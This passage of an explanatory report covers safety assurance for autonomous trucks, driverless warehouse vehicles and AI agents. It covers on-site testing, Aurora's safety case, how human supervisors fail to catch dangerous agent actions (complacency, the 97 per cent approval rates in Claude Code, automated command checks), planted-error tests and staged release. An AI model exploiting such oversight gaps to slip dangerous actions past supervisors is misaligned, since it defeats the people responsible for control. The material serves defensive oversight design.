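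Supporters can reply that a company without a safety case still relies on an argument when it releases an agent, but an unwritten one that nobody can check. That is a good reason to write the case, but it does not remove the bias. The company can reduce the bias by fixing its claims and pass marks before testing, and by recording every failed run and abandoned test. It should also ask reviewers who do not report to the project's manager to read the case and find the strongest evidence against release. Those reviewers need the authority to stop the launch, because otherwise a team under pressure can answer each criticism by rewriting the argument without changing the agent.

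## On-site tests of warehouse vehicles and driverless trucks

Simulations can supply much of the evidence for a safety case, but they cannot show how quickly a particular vehicle stops on a particular floor. The company has to measure that on site, with real loads, before anyone works near the vehicle.

### Stopping distance

The earlier braking calculation leaves out the distance a vehicle covers while its sensors detect a person and its brakes engage. With that delay t added, for speed v and braking rate a:

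stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

A hypothetical warehouse vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It covers 0.6 metres before it starts braking and 1.3 metres while braking, about 1.9 metres in all. If its scanner detects people up to 2.5 metres ahead, it stops in time.

On a damp floor the same vehicle might brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared. It would then need 3.1 metres to stop and would hit someone standing 2.5 metres away. The company could dry the floor or limit the speed to 1.7 metres per second, which would shorten the stopping distance to 2.3 metres. Heavy loads, slopes and worn brakes also lengthen the stopping distance.

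Blind spots shorten the distance available for stopping. If a worker may step out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the vehicle should pass the rack at no more than about 1.2 metres per second, even on a dry floor. A scanner that sweeps a flat plane near the floor detects legs but can miss the raised forks of a parked forklift. A worker walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2.6 metres in the time the vehicle takes to stop from full speed.

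For a truck at 65 miles an hour (29 metres per second) with a delay of half a second, illustrative braking rates give these distances:

| Road | Braking rate | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4 m/s² | 120 m |
| Wet | 2 m/s² | 225 m |
| Icy | 1 m/s² | 435 m |

Sensors on Aurora's driverless trucks detect objects more than 400 yards (366 metres) away, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. That range would be ample on the wet road but might not be enough on the icy one, and a bend or the crest of a hill can hide an object at any distance. The operational domain therefore needs speed limits for each kind of weather.

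### Commissioning a warehouse vehicle

Commissioning is the set of checks that a machine must pass on site before it enters service. The main international standard for driverless warehouse vehicles is ISO 3691-4. In the United States, ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, with one part for manufacturers and another for the integrators who install the robots. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms, so it applies when an arm loads the vehicles or is mounted on one.

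A manufacturer's certificate does not cover the building where the vehicle will operate. ISO (2023) states that the condition of the operating zone has a significant effect on safety, and Annex A of the standard sets out how to prepare the zone. Engineers should walk every route and measure the gap between the vehicle and fixed objects, because the vehicle could trap a person against a rack. The usual clearance is half a metre on each side. Where there is less, the company may need slower speeds, warnings or a fence.

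Testers next check whether the vehicle detects people. They should place objects, not people, in its path. They typically use an upright cylinder about as thick as a lower leg and a larger one lying on the floor like a fallen person. They should repeat the test at each permitted speed, in both directions and on bends, where the scanner may be pointing away from the path.

Testers need to check both the protective stop, which a safety device triggers (for example, when the scanner detects a leg), and the emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button. They also need to confirm that the vehicle doesn't restart unexpectedly. ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023 Driverless Industrial Trucks* explains that the brakes must also act when power fails or the vehicle loses control of its speed or steering, and must stop the vehicle within the range at which it detects people.

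ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of the standard, also has separate clauses for stability and dynamic tests. On site, testers should use the heaviest load, the tallest load and an off-centre one, since a vehicle that brakes hard enough to protect a person could tip its load onto them.

| Check on site | Invented test | Reason to refuse sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | Measure every aisle with goods on the racks | Pallets stick out and narrow the gap to 30 cm |
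| Detection | Place the leg-sized cylinder on each bend | Vehicle touches the cylinder |
| Protective stop | Stop from full speed on the dampest permitted floor | Stop takes 3.1 m and the scanner covers 2.5 m |
| Load | Brake on the steepest ramp with the tallest load | Load shifts or a wheel lifts |
| Loss of power | Cut the power at full speed | Vehicle coasts |
| Robot arm | Enter the loading area with a test dummy | Vehicle stops but the arm keeps moving |

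The people who sign off should include someone from the operating company with the authority to refuse approval. The sign-off record needs to include the software version, floor condition, loads and scanner settings. Many safety scanners produce a checksum, a number that changes when anyone alters the settings, so it is quick to check later whether they are still the same. A new rack or resurfaced floor can make the sign-off out of date even if the software hasn't changed.

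### Keeping the safety function apart from the planner

ISO 3691-4 treats detecting people as a safety function that must meet performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this for a learned route planner through testing alone would take an unrealistic three million failure-free hours. Manufacturers therefore use a certified scanner and a simple safety controller that can stop the wheels, and let the planner change only the route and the requested speed.

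The separation between the planner and the safety controller is easy to lose. A vehicle often has to shrink its scanner's protective field to enter a narrow loading bay, because the scanner would otherwise treat the walls as obstacles. If the planner decides when to shrink the field, an error in its map could leave the vehicle unable to detect some obstacles in an open aisle. The safety controller should make that decision, using inputs such as certified wheel-speed sensors and a fixed marker at the bay.

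Even with the separation intact, a fleet-level planner such as the hypothetical dispatch agent can create dangers that no single vehicle detects. It could line up ten vehicles across a fire exit, each at a safe distance from the next. It could send a tall load along a route where the floor slopes, or direct most of the traffic over a crossing that staff use at shift change.

In that last case the vehicles would probably stop for people every time. But each stop leaves one less safeguard against a collision, and frequent stops tempt staff to step round the vehicles or ask for a smaller protective field. During site tests, the company should count protective stops by place and hour. If one crossing accounts for 40 of the day's 50 stops, it needs a new route or a barrier, even if the brakes work well. A fire drill with the full fleet running will show whether the vehicles clear the exits.

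Injury figures offer little help in setting these limits. A company would need to know the number of injuries per hour that driverless warehouse vehicles work near people, and the comparable rate for forklifts with drivers. No public source gives both, so the company has to rely mainly on its own records of stops and near misses.

### Aurora's safety case and launch

Fences and floor markings can't be used to protect people on a public motorway, so Aurora had to argue that its truck could cope with whatever other road users did. It made this argument in a safety case, using a framework that starts from the claim that the truck is acceptably safe to operate on public roads and divides it into five smaller claims.

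| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Proficient | The truck drives safely when everything works |
| Fail-safe | It stays safe when a part fails |
| Continuously improving | The company finds and corrects safety problems |
| Resilient | The truck copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events |
| Trustworthy | The company is fit to run the service |

Aurora "closes" the case when it judges that the evidence supports every claim. Aurora's *Guiding the Industry* says the company has done this for several product releases.

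Transport Topics reports that Aurora ran a four-year pilot before the launch, with more than 10,000 deliveries over 3 million miles. Its chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that the supporting work included nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. The average of about 270 tests per requirement doesn't show how difficult the tests were or how many the system failed at first. The pilot mileage is also far below the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated for driverless cars.

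Aurora also published a 75-page Driverless Safety Report, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*. FleetOwner lists the federal and Texas agencies that received a briefing on the truck's readiness. A briefing gives an agency the chance to object but is not an approval, and Aurora made the final judgement on whether the truck was ready.

The service began between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, with an observer in the back of the cab on some trips.

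### The observer's return to the front seat

On 16 May, less than three weeks after the launch became public, Aurora announced that the observer would move to the driver's seat. PACCAR, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, had asked for this because its base vehicle contained prototype parts. Urmson replied that the testing and analysis behind the safety case showed nobody needed to sit there, but Aurora respected the request. The trucks had by then covered more than 6,000 driverless miles.

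Urmson did not name the parts, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. But the disagreement shows a weakness in relying on the developer's own safety case, because Aurora's driving system depends on brakes, steering and power supplies made by another company, and that company was not ready to operate without a person in the seat. A haulier should ask for written approval from both companies.

It is also unclear how much protection the change added. Aurora said the observer would not operate the vehicle and the system would still do all the driving, including pulling over. Someone who is not expected to drive may be slow to take over in an emergency.

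### Aurora in late 2026

Aurora expanded the service through software releases. According to Jacobs in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, the first release covered daytime driving between Dallas and Houston, and later ones added night driving, the road west to El Paso, and the wider range of terrain and climate across the southern states. The longest route, from Fort Worth to Phoenix, takes about 15 hours.

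Aurora removed the observer in July 2026, when it introduced second-generation equipment on International LT trucks after closing a new safety case for them, FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reports. PACCAR had not changed its position. Later that month, its chief executive said the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. Volvo, another partner, had not fully approved operation without an observer either.

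Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. In October it said that late hardware deliveries and component quality checks had slowed assembly, and that it aimed to reach its target production rate by early December (finanzen.at, *Aurora*, 2026).

By the end of June 2026, the trucks had covered nearly 440,000 "driverless" miles, a misleading term because an observer was in the cab for most of them. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), Aurora reported no collisions attributed to its system in the first 100,000 miles, and it still claimed a perfect safety record at 250,000. If that record is accurate, it supports an upper limit of about one such collision per 83,000 miles. But 250,000 miles is too few to tell us much about the rate of deaths, which are far rarer. The count also leaves out collisions attributed to other causes, so a fair comparison with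 human drivers would need to include every crash, whoever was at fault.

### Kodiak's slower route to the highway

Kodiak, a rival developer, first ran trucks with nobody on board on private oilfield roads in Texas, where traffic is lighter and slower. On public roads it kept a person in the cab for longer than Aurora did. Over four years it delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA with a safety observer on board, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*. In autumn 2026 it said runs without an observer were "only months away".

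Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported in September that Kodiak's long-haul safety case was 93 per cent complete and that the company still expected to launch by the end of the year. The percentage is useful for planning but is a poor measure of safety, because the remaining 7 per cent could be paperwork or the claim that the truck stays in its lane after a tyre bursts. Kodiak's experience on private roads helps show that its equipment is durable, but provides little evidence of how its trucks would perform in motorway traffic.

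### The dispute over warning beacons

US rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway to put out three warning devices within 10 minutes, one about 10 feet away and two about 100 feet away. A truck with nobody on board can't do this. Aurora asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused the proposal in December 2024 because it lacked the monitoring needed to ensure safety. Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after receiving a temporary waiver. In October 2026, the agency granted a five-year exemption for Level 4 trucks, which drive without human help within a stated domain. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* gives this history.

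The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers and so has an interest in keeping drivers, opposed the exemption. It argued that the research Aurora cited did not cover the full range of curves, hills, weather, trailers and failures. A beacon may also be useless if the truck is on its side or its lights fail. FMCSA acknowledged these limits but answered that triangles fall over too, that drivers sometimes misplace them, and that it had no data showing beacons fail more often.

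FMCSA's answer addresses beacon failures better than beacon position. A triangle 100 feet behind a truck can warn drivers who are still below the crest of a hill and may not be able to see a working beacon on the cab. The lack of data is also a reason to collect it. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) lists conditions that should help: beacons must be on within five minutes, and operators must report crashes within five days and submit annual reports.

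A van driver has challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court. On 5 October, the court refused to suspend them. The driver then offered what he described as internal material from an Aurora employee about operations and safety. Aurora asked the court to seal it as proprietary, and no court has tested the allegations.

OOIDA also accuses the industry of resisting even minimal transparency. Aurora has published its framework and safety report, which is more than many companies disclose. These documents describe the argument but don't give outsiders all the evidence they need to check it.

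### Machinery and vehicle rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines either to work in an enclosed area or to detect people and obstacles. A supervisor must also be able to stop them remotely. An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A warehouse vehicle that detects people with a conventional certified scanner probably won't need this assessment, even if an AI agent plans its routes.

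Since the Omnibus, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements can apply to these vehicles only through machinery law, and not before August 2028. Until then, buyers should concentrate on the Machinery Regulation. They should also ask which law a supplier's declaration refers to, because an annex in the final draft of ISO 3691-4 links the standard to the old Machinery Directive.

The United States has no federal approval test for a truck's driving system. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet equipment standards, and FMCSA regulates the companies that operate them. States decide much of the rest. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless operation. In California, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the state's rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first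 self-driving trucks are already testing*).

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles, describes what a safety case should cover and calls for independent assessment. It sets no minimum mileage or pass mark for driving, so the usefulness of a claim to follow it depends on the assessor's report.

| Rule or standard | Applies to | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | 2023 edition current |
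| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots in the US | Voluntary; manufacturer and integrator parts published |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robot arms and their installation | Revised in 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines placed on the EU market | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | Voluntary; third edition published in 2023 |
| FMCSA beacon exemption | Level 4 trucks in the US | In force until 7 October 2031 |
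| California truck rules | Autonomous trucks in the state | First test permits issued; union lawsuit filed |

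## Preparing the people who supervise the agent

Aurora moved its observer into the driver's seat but did not ask that person to drive. A control-room supervisor can be in a similar position, responsible for an agent but with no practical way to correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control. To avoid this, the company should decide exactly what the supervisor will do and then test whether a person can do it.

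### Three supervisory roles

A supervisor can approve each action before it takes effect, as the flow manager does in the invented cases; watch the agent and step in only when something looks wrong, as the dispatch agent's supervisor does; or take over after an alarm, as the data centre's night staff do.

| Role | Time | Information | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Enough to check every proposal properly | The action's likely effect, from data the agent did not supply | Telling sound proposals from faulty ones at the pace of a real shift |
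| Intervene by exception | Enough to notice an error and stop it before it does harm | A live view of the agent's actions and of the conditions around it | Spotting a rare error after hours of correct work |
| Take over after an alarm | Enough to understand the situation and act | What failed, what the agent did last and how it left the equipment | Running the operation without the agent |

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention, and either can fail on its own. A supervisor may lack the right information, overlook it or misread it. A supervisor who understands the problem may still be unwilling to stop the agent or lack permission to do so. For example, a warehouse that pays supervisors a bonus for orders shipped gives them a reason to keep the vehicles moving. Assigning two supervisors to the same task can also weaken oversight, because each may expect the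 other to act.

### How often people approve dangerous actions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when it is wrong. Complacency means checking automation less often than the task requires. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), both experts and beginners become complacent, and highly reliable systems make complacency more likely. If an agent improves from one error a day to one a month, its supervisor may therefore become less likely to catch the remaining error.

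Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measures the problem in software work. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 per cent of its requests to run commands or take similar actions. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. In a separate experiment, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6 per cent). The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

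An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. People had stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, so human approval would have added very little to the automated check. If people and the check had failed independently, people would have stopped about 16.

Anthropic sells the agent and used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer repairing a live service. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

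People may review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A repair agent could ask its supervisor to approve a whole repair plan, provided a gateway then rejects any command outside that plan.

Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted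 to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users missed.

Some people have the opposite problem and trust automation too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed an AI system's incorrect advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not cover problems that people overlook because the AI gives no warning, as could happen if the flow agent failed to propose a delay.

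In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2026), experienced air traffic controllers were hesitant to accept AI solutions because they worried about losing time and control. A company should therefore measure how often flow managers reject good proposals, which causes delays, and how often they accept bad ones, which can overload a sector.

### Taking over when automation fails

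The more work automation does, the harder it can be to take over from it. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested this with 204 students in an air traffic simulation. For half the students, the automation highlighted conflicts (aircraft that might come too close to each other) and left the decision to the students. For the other half, it resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

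The students whose automation only highlighted aircraft were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed. Across both groups, they resolved fewer of these conflicts when their workload or fatigue increased. Higher trust was associated with more successful takeovers in this experiment but with slower takeovers in an earlier study by the same team, so a trust questionnaire cannot replace a timed test.

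A company should not copy a takeover time from this experiment. The students faced a failure in one conflict out of five, and a supervisor whose agent fails once a month will probably react more slowly. The time also depends on the equipment and on whether the supervisor is at the screen or elsewhere in the building.

### Calculating the approval workload

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions an hour and refers 5 per cent of them to a supervisor, who needs three minutes to check each one:

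500 × 0.05 × 3 = 75 minutes of work per hour

One person cannot check 25 referrals an hour, even without a break. The supervisor can check 20, so the queue grows by five an hour. After eight hours, 40 referrals are waiting and a new one will wait two hours. In practice, the supervisor would probably keep up by checking less carefully.

| Remedy | Approval work per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second supervisor | 37.5 minutes each | Another salary on every shift |
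| Slow the agent to 240 actions an hour | 36 minutes | Less than half the output |
| Refer only 2.4 per cent of actions | 36 minutes | 13 more actions an hour go ahead without review |
| Halve the checking time with a better display | 37.5 minutes | Design work, and errors that the display does not reveal |
| Make half the referred actions reversible and let them proceed | 37.5 minutes | Someone must notice a mistake while it is still reversible |

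Even with two supervisors, referrals will sometimes arrive faster than people can check them. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying checking times, nearly half the referrals have to wait, for four minutes on average. A vehicle can usually stand still for that long, but a cooling fault may need a faster response.

A better display is also hard to design. In the air traffic study, students liked a heat map that showed possible conflicts, but experienced controllers warned that it could clutter the screen and preferred a tool that gave one clear solution. Such a tool saves time but gives the supervisor less to check the solution against.

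Supervisors may not check carefully even when their workload is manageable. An agent that runs all week at the original rate makes 4,200 referrals. If only one is dangerous, a supervisor who approves everything will be right 99.98 per cent of the time and may never notice the mistake. CISA therefore tells companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. It helps the supervisor more if the agent refers fewer harmless actions than if someone reminds the supervisor to pay attention.

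### When a person is too slow

CISA advises limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, which seems to conflict with its warning that problems can escalate before operators notice. EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A company can answer that question by comparing the time the person would have with the time they would need.

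Take the earlier cooling example, with its 27 °C limit, its warming rate of 0.5 °C a minute and a conventional controller that needs three minutes to take effect. An alarm at 25 °C would leave a person one minute to hear it, understand it and make the switch. If that takes ten minutes, the air reaches 31.5 °C:

25 + 0.5 × (10 + 3) = 31.5 °C

To give the person ten minutes, the alarm would have to sound at 20.5 °C, which could be a normal temperature for the building. Staff would then hear it constantly and start to ignore it. An automatic switch to the backup controller is the better choice here.

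Having a person approve every set point would not solve the problem either. The cooling agent sends 12 an hour, nearly all harmless, and a tired night worker would probably approve them by habit. The flow manager is in a better position if proposals arrive an hour before departure, because there is time to check them and the manager may have information the agent lacks, such as that a controller has just gone home ill.

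Automatic backup should act without waiting for a person, but a person should be called afterwards because the backup responds only to conditions its designers foresaw. This is the main argument against automatic backup. A person can improvise, for example by moving work to another building when both chillers fail. People should also approve changes to the agent's limits and its return to service after a stop, because those decisions are rare and there is time to consider them.

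### Testing the supervisor and agent together

The exam that Carvell and colleagues adapted for air traffic agents tested the agents alone. Before its agents go live, a company also needs to test them with the people who will supervise them, using the real screens, alarms and staffing levels.

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes a useful design. Participants controlled simulated traffic for eight minutes with high automation, eight with ordinary tools and eight with high automation that malfunctioned. Traffic stayed heavy, averaging more than 15 aircraft, so differences in traffic are less likely to explain changes in performance. However, 24 minutes is too short to reproduce the boredom of a night shift.

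In a hypothetical test for the dispatch agent, ten supervisors each work three full shifts in a simulator. Testers plant one dangerous job in each shift, at an unpredictable time and sometimes in the last hour. The supervisors know that testers may plant errors, but not when or what kind. In other runs, testers make the agent stop without warning, fail to recall a vehicle from a closed aisle or raise a false alarm.

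The company should set the pass marks before the test starts.

| Measure | Invented pass mark |
|---|---|
| Planted dangerous jobs that supervisors stop | All 30 |
| Time from the error to an effective stop | At most 60 seconds, if a vehicle needs 90 to reach the aisle |
| Safe jobs that supervisors stop by mistake | No more than 1 in 200 |
| Work completed after the agent stops | At least 90 per cent of what the team managed before it had an agent |

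If the supervisors stop all 30 dangerous jobs, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than about one in ten under the same conditions. That assurance is far too weak to protect someone in an aisle, so the locked gate is still necessary. Supervisors will probably miss a larger share in live work, because dangerous errors should be much rarer there than one per shift. The company should also check each person's results, since one supervisor may react too slowly even when the group's total is good.

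Fixed pass marks suit errors that could injure someone. For other skills, the company could assess candidates without a numerical pass mark, as the assessors in the air traffic exam did. They would not usually fail a candidate for small, isolated errors, but could for a repeated pattern of errors.

If the team fails the test, more training is only one possible remedy. A supervisor who didn't see an alarm may need a different screen, and one who saw it but ran out of time may need a slower agent or an automatic backup. The company should then repeat the test with new errors, because the supervisors will remember the old ones.

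### Keeping the ability to work without the agent

Supervisors who rarely do the work themselves may forget how. CISA warns that operators can lose the manual skills they need when AI fails. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* (2019) describes the same risk for controllers who mostly monitor automation, along with reduced attention and awareness of the traffic. It proposes measuring controllers' brain activity and eye movements and adjusting the level of automation to match their vigilance. Staff may object to such close monitoring, and regular manual practice is simpler.

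Neither source covers how quickly skills fade, so the company should measure its own staff's skills before go-live and again in regular drills. Suppose dispatchers used to assign 400 jobs an hour by hand, and the agent assigns 600. In a two-hour drill without the agent, about 400 fewer jobs would be assigned. The first drills should take place in a simulator, because an out-of-practice team could cause an accident in the live warehouse. New recruits need full manual training, since they have no old skills to refresh.

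Supervisors should also practise checking the agent. CISA suggests teaching staff to compare AI output with other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that UK air traffic controllers work safely with imperfect tools because they have learned from daily use and from colleagues where those tools are unreliable. Nobody has that experience with a new agent, so trainers should show supervisors failures from its earlier tests and let them practise responding.

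If a team fails a drill, the company should not rely on that team to take over the agent's work manually until the team has retrained and passed. Until then, the company needs another backup for that team's shifts or has to run them without the agent, at a pace the team can manage safely.

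## Releasing the agent in stages

Once the agent and its supervisors have passed their tests, the company can start giving the agent live work. The company can then give the agent more authority or a larger part of the operation, but it should change only one at a time. If a warehouse lets its agent act without approval and adds a second building in the same week, and near misses then rise, nobody will know which change caused the increase.

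### Five stages and their gates

A stage gate is a decision point between two stages. The company sets the pass marks for each gate before the earlier stage begins. The table gives made-up examples for the dispatch agent.

| Stage | Entry test | What to watch | When to stop | Who lets it start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Agent passes the simulator scenarios, and the live system rejects its commands | Forbidden jobs, slow answers, choices that dispatchers judge worse than their own | A command reaches a vehicle | Warehouse manager |
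| Advice | No job into a closed aisle during shadow mode | Rejected suggestions and the reasons for them | Agent suggests a job that could injure someone | Warehouse manager |
| Action after approval | Supervisors pass the planted-error test, and the stop control works on real vehicles | Time spent on each approval, planted errors caught | A supervisor approves a planted dangerous job | Manager and safety reviewer |
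| Automatic action within narrow limits | Gates pass their site tests, and staff pass a drill without the agent | Jobs the gateway rejects, protective stops, near misses | A vehicle reaches a locked gate | Manager and safety reviewer |
| Wider use | Every condition on the stage's list has occurred or staff have staged it | The same measures, for each site and shift | One site exceeds its limit and returns to the previous stage | Head of operations and safety reviewer |

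The safety reviewer should not report to the warehouse manager, who is responsible for output. Any supervisor on shift should be able to stop the agent without asking either of them. After a stop, the people who approved the stage decide whether the agent can resume.

Gates fail when a company that has already announced a launch date lowers a pass mark the agent has missed. One protection is a rule that changing a pass mark restarts the stage.

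### Shadow mode and advice

In shadow mode, the agent works on live data while software records its actions without carrying them out. Live data includes late messages, readings from broken sensors and odd requests that a simulator's designers may not have thought of. Because the agent moves no vehicles, the company can test it across the whole warehouse, day and night, from the start.

As in a replay, testers can judge only one decision at a time, because the warehouse follows the staff's choices rather than the agent's. This is a bigger problem for a language-model agent that works in several steps. If a repair agent tries to restart a server, the shadow system can't carry out the restart, so it must return a made-up reply or end the run. Testers can judge the decision to restart, but they need a working copy of the service to see what the agent would do next.

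In the advice stage, staff see the agent's suggestions and carry out the ones they accept. Because the suggestions influence staff, their choices are no longer an independent standard for judging the agent. The company can restore a fair test by hiding the suggestions on alternate days and comparing delays and near misses on those days with those on days when they are shown.

A high acceptance rate could mean that the advice is good or that dispatchers have stopped checking it. The reasons for rejections are more useful. If dispatchers reject 30 suggestions in a week and 22 involve the same loading bay, engineers can start by checking how the agent handles that bay.

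Carrying out an agent's advice by hand is tedious, as Google's operators found before the company automated its data-centre cooling. The tedium is a reason to want the next stage, but it isn't evidence that the agent is ready.

### Approved and automatic action

In the approval stage, the agent carries out each job only after a supervisor accepts it. With 17 of the warehouse's 40 vehicles, the dispatch agent would make about 255 decisions an hour, which leaves 14 seconds to check each one. With four vehicles it would make 60, or one a minute. The company should therefore begin this stage with four vehicles at most.

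Testers can plant dangerous jobs among the real ones to find out whether supervisors are still checking. The gateway must discard every planted job, even if a supervisor approves it.

The agent then begins to act without approval, but only within narrow limits. It might control 17 vehicles in one part of the warehouse during one eight-hour shift, making about 2,000 decisions a day. The company should count guardrail interventions as well as accidents. If the gateway rejects five jobs a week because the aisle is closed, the agent has a fault even though nobody has been hurt.

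### How long a stage should last

At 2,000 decisions a day, the agent makes 3,000 in a day and a half. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 decisions without a serious error support a serious error rate below 1 in 1,000. This is a weak result, because an agent with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would average two serious errors a day. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 decisions without a serious error, or 150 days.

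A day and a half is also too short to include a holiday peak, and it probably wouldn't include a storm or system failure. The company should list the conditions that the agent must handle and work out how long each will take to appear. The frequencies in this table are invented.

| Condition | How often it occurs | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday peak | Weekly | Run for at least four weeks |
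| Late list of closed aisles | 1 decision in 1,000 | Collect 300 cases, mostly in shadow mode |
| Storm that delays lorries | About once a month | Run for 90 days |
| Failure of the warehouse network | Twice a year | Cause one deliberately on a quiet shift |
| Holiday peak | Yearly | Use shadow mode during the first peak |

If storms arrive at random about once every 30 days, a stage of length T days has this chance of including at least one:

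1 − e^(−T/30)

That gives about 5 per cent for a day and a half and 95 per cent for 90 days. One storm is still little evidence, but it can reveal a fault that ordinary days would not.

Handling 300 late lists without a serious error would support a failure rate below 1 in 100 for such lists. At 2,000 decisions a day, the agent would take 150 days to encounter 300 late lists. In shadow mode across the whole warehouse, where it makes 14,400 decisions a day, it would take three weeks.

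In this example, the automatic stage should last about 90 days. If the holiday peak arrives before the agent has run through a peak in shadow mode, people should dispatch the vehicles until it is over. The company loses some savings by waiting, but it avoids trying the agent for the first time when the aisles are fullest.

### Canary release and rollback in data centres

Data-centre engineers can often get an answer much sooner. In a canary release, they give a new version of the software a small share of the live work and leave the rest to the old version. They compare the two over the same period, so a change in traffic affects both. If the new version does worse, they roll back to the previous version or state.

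Suppose a service answers 100,000 requests an hour. The old version fails on 0.1 per cent of them, and a faulty new version fails on 2 per cent. If the new version handled all the requests, it would cause about 2,000 failures an hour. If it handled 1 per cent of them, it would cause about 20, compared with about one if the old version handled the same number. Engineers could see that difference within an hour, and a program could roll the release back without waiting for them.

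This comparison misses some faults. A program that slowly uses up memory may run well for an hour and crash after three days. A fault that affects only one customer's data will not show up if that customer is outside the canary group.

A canary release also needs many similar events. If a repair agent handles 20 faults a day and the new version receives 5 per cent of them, the new version will handle one a day, and comparing it with the old version could take months.

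Rolling a repair agent back to its old version does not undo the new version's actions, such as deleting a customer's records. The old version may also be unable to read records that the new one saved in a different format. Engineers should rehearse a rollback using data that the new version has already changed.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its Falcon security software to customers around the world at once. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows the risk of skipping a staged release.

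The update was a file of instructions for detecting attacks. It used 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. A fault in CrowdStrike's checking program had let the file through, and earlier tests had not covered the 21st input.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not start properly to download the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one. Airlines around the world cancelled flights. Delta cancelled about 7,000 over five days, partly because it struggled to restore its crew-tracking system.

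Customers could already choose to run an older version of the main Falcon program, but that choice did not cover these detection files. Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing the files in stages, starting with a canary group, and gave customers more control over when to receive them. It also added a check on the number of inputs, expanded its tests and hired outside reviewers.

Companies that use AI agents can leave the same gap if they release new models in stages but send new prompts or rule files to every site at once. Any file that can change what the agent does needs a staged release.

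### Starting physical work

Canary release is poorly suited to warehouses and other physical operations, mainly because a rollback cannot undo an injury. Giving an agent even a small share of the work can therefore be too risky if it has not passed its earlier tests.

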